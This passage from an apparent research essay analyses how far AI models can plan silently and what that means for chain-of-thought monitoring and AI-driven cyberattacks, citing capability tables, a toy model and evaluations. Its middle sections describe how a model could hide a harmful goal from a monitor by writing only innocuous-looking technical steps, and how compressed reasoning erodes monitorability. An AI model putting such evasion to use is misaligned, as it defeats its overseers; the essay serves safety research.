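| Answer only, mixed tasks | GPT-5.5 | 3 minutes |
| Answer only, mixed tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Probably 15 to 40 minutes |
| Anything, as an agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54 minutes |
| Anything, as an agent | o3 | About 1.5 hours |
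| Anything, as an agent | Best models of late 2026 | About a working week |

The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both from early 2025, come from *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, and the last row is Faisal's. Writing and using tools now appear to multiply a model's reach by about eighty, though this ratio is only a rough indication because the rows use different kinds of task.

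Half an hour of silent mathematics is also not the same as half an hour of silent planning. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, made up new questions that chain several facts together. In one, the model has to identify the inventor whom Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Making the question longer by describing each place instead of naming it made it much harder:

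| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but the river is the longest one through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but Ulm is Albert Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani thinks a person who knew the facts could answer any of these questions in under two minutes. By this measure, Astra's silent limit is four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

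The kind of step matters too. On a simple lookup task, Astra followed chains of up to ten steps without a mistake. But it solved only 31% of Sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles (a similar number puzzle with added arithmetic), compared with 25% and 3% for GPT-5.5. Every number in these puzzles has to satisfy several conditions at once, so the capacity view would predict low scores. A plan with many interlocking conditions may resemble a Sudoku more than a chain of lookups. But the serial-depth view can also explain the low scores, because solving a Sudoku usually takes a lot of trial and error.

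The silent horizon is even shorter when a higher success rate is required. The same estimate puts Astra's horizon at 19 minutes for 50% success and about a minute and a half for 80%. Someone planning a crime they can attempt only once would want much better odds than 50%.

The cause of the jump is unclear. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, Astra uses recurrent depth, a form of looping. That fits the serial-depth view, except that the number of successive steps Astra can take silently is apparently within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Subramani suggests that looping helps by giving the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. This would solve the problem Biran and colleagues found, where the second lookup starts too late. If so, a modest increase in depth could greatly extend how far a model can plan from memory.

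### Would the writing reveal the plan?

An OpenAI experiment bears on the second premise. OpenAI gave Astra programming work along with unrelated maths problems and told it to hide the maths. Astra normally needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve these problems. It could solve them, but a second model that read both its reasoning and its actions detected the maths every time. So at least for problems of this length, Astra still had to reason where another model could see it.

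But a model that has to write some of its reasoning doesn't have to write the part that would reveal a harmful goal. A goal like "steal the files" is much smaller than the plan for achieving it, and would fit into the J-space on any estimate of its size. The model could leave the goal unwritten and write only the technical steps, which might look the same as those of a legitimate security test. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. A tight internal limit therefore restricts how complicated an unwritten plan can be, but does very little to stop a model from hiding its goal.

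A silent aim must last to guide a long task. The model can form it again from the context in each forward pass, or use attention to read it from the vectors at an earlier position. The models Huang and colleagues tested were very bad at sticking to a number they had supposedly chosen, which suggests that models don't readily maintain a silent aim. But those models are old, and a harmful aim that follows from the situation would be much easier to form again than an arbitrary number.

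The third premise is that people can understand what the model writes. By default they can, because models learn to reason from human text and mostly use words in the ordinary way. Korbak and colleagues list several developments that could change this:

- Training that rewards only correct answers gives a model no reason to keep its reasoning in clear English.
- If developers reward reasoning for looking good, it may no longer reflect how the model reaches its decisions.
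- Rewarding good-looking final answers could have a similar effect, since the same weights often produce both the answers and the reasoning.
- Models that reason in vectors might not need to write their reasoning at all.

By September 2026 there were signs that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring was becoming less reliable. AISI found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than that of earlier models and had more unclear phrases, though it could still generally be followed. According to OpenAI, Astra also tends to write less and to leave out information a reader would need, and it seems to depend less on putting its reasoning into words and to be less inclined to do so. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as saying "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

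This trend may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates cases where the text lacks the relevant information from cases where the information is there but unreadable, or where the reader draws the wrong conclusion. The researchers found that training a model to keep its reasoning informative helped, even in models whose reasoning had already become less informative. They don't yet know how well the improvement would survive further training, particularly as silent reasoning gets better. Such training could preserve a model's propensity to write out its reasoning, but it can't make writing necessary again once the model can do without it.

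### A simple model of how planning grows

The four views lead to different expectations about how planning ability will develop, and a toy model makes the differences clearer.

Start with capacity. Suppose the hardest step of a plan requires a model to consider $k$ linked items together, and that the step can't be split up. If the model can hold $C$ items, then on a strict capacity view

$$P(\text{success}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \leq C \\ 0 & \text{if } k > C \end{cases}$$

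A plan that includes a step with eight linked items fails completely until $C$ reaches eight, and then it works. Writing more doesn't help unless the model can split the step, in which case only the largest remaining part has to fit within $C$.

On the serial-depth view, the important quantity is $D$, the number of the plan's steps that fit into one forward pass. A plan with $n$ steps that must happen in order can stay entirely silent only if $n \leq D$. A longer plan is still possible, but the model has to write down at least

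$$w = \left\lceil \frac{n}{D} \right\rceil - 1$$

intermediate results along the way. With $D = 4$, a 40-step plan requires at least nine written results. With $D = 8$ it requires four, with $D = 20$ just one, and with $D = 40$ none. Writing unrelated text in between doesn't get around this, because filler adds no serial steps.

If this is right, models will write sparser plans before they stop writing them down altogether. Astra's shorter reasoning might be a sign of this, though a model could also write less because developers trained it to be brief.

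On the control view, success depends on how reliably the model keeps to the plan. Reliability compounds over the steps, so a small improvement at each step makes a long plan much more likely to succeed. The table compares this prediction with that of a strict capacity limit for five hypothetical generations of a model.

| Generation | Items the model can hold | Success on a plan with 8 linked items | Reliability per step | Success on a 50-step plan |
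|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 95% | 8% |
| 2 | 5 | 0% | 97% | 22% |
| 3 | 6 | 0% | 98% | 36% |
| 4 | 7 | 0% | 99% | 61% |
| 5 | 8 | 100% | 99.5% | 78% |

Someone who tested only the plan with eight linked items would see no progress until the fifth generation, even though results on the 50-step plan would improve in every generation.

If lack of practice is the limit, models would improve suddenly in the fields developers train them on and little elsewhere. A model might become good at attacking computer networks long before it could manage a financial fraud of similar complexity. The improvement would be sudden because a plan can involve many kinds of step. If a plan involves ten and training has covered each with a probability of 50%, the chance that it has covered all ten is about 0.1%. At 90% coverage, the chance is 35%.

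The contrast between sudden and gradual growth is less sharp in practice. A real store's capacity probably varies, so a plan near the limit would sometimes work. Different plans also have different values of $k$, so average performance over many plans could rise smoothly even if each plan had a sharp threshold. But this offers little reassurance, because a harmful goal usually needs only one plan that works. If someone can reach the same goal by a plan with five linked items or a plan with eight, the danger starts once the store can hold five.

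Each view also suggests its own warning signs. Under a capacity limit, testers should use plans that differ only in the number of linked items and track how many a model can handle. A model that handles seven items is close to handling eight, even if it has never succeeded with eight. Under a step limit, testers should watch for changes in architecture and for models using fewer written steps on the same task. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the longest series of computing steps that doesn't pass through anything readable, such as written reasoning, and encourages AI companies to share information of this kind. On the control view, the best sign is how far a model gets before its first uncorrected mistake. On the practice view, the best sign is what developers are training models on.

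Extrapolating past trends is safest if reliability is the limit. METR did this in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, projecting the trend in agents' time horizons six months ahead to judge whether OpenAI's models could become dangerous in that period. The same approach worked badly for silent reasoning. From data up to April 2026, Ward and colleagues estimated that silent horizons would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but Astra may have reached that length in September 2026. This shows that extrapolating a steady trend can miss a jump. It doesn't prove that a hard threshold exists, because a change in training or architecture could also speed up gradual progress.

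### Cyberattacks by agents that can write

Attacks on computer networks are the best-measured form of dangerous planning. UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to complete a series of dependent steps. The models work as agents, so they can write out their reasoning, run commands and read the results. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* notes that these ranges lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected real network.

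Progress on these ranges looks gradual if you count steps but sudden if you count completed attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network. According to 4o4-ai's *Import AI 450*, a second-hand summary, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps in August 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 with the same budget in February 2026. A count of completed attacks would have shown none of that improvement. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of AISI's end-to-end attacks and GPT-5.5 was the second.

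In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that agents' cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* says it was unclear whether this was a faster trend or a single jump.

The Decoder reports that a new version of Claude Mythos then became the first model to complete all the attack simulations AISI had at the time.

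The move from partial attacks to complete ones looks like the threshold that the capacity view predicts, but a steady gain in reliability over many steps, or one new skill that the attack requires, could also cause a sudden change in completed attacks. Tests by another organisation, Irregular, show less abrupt changes. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, average success on complete attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. In separate tests on real software and hardware, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, while neither model solved any in the most difficult group. These results are closer to what the control and practice views predict, although a mixture of tasks with different thresholds could also produce them.

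The cyber results provide very little evidence about silent planning, because the agents could write down everything they discovered. But they show that a limit on silent planning wouldn't prevent a model from carrying out a complicated attack. At most, the limit would force the model to leave a written record, which would help stop the attack only if someone read it in time.

AISI's silent tests of Astra didn't involve agents, so nobody has published the most helpful comparison. Researchers could run the same agent on a simulated network with and without written reasoning between its commands, and vary how many facts about the network it has to combine to choose its next move. If the agent without written reasoning did well on long attacks with simple decisions but failed whenever a decision depended on six or seven facts, that would be the first direct evidence for the capacity view from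 a dangerous task.
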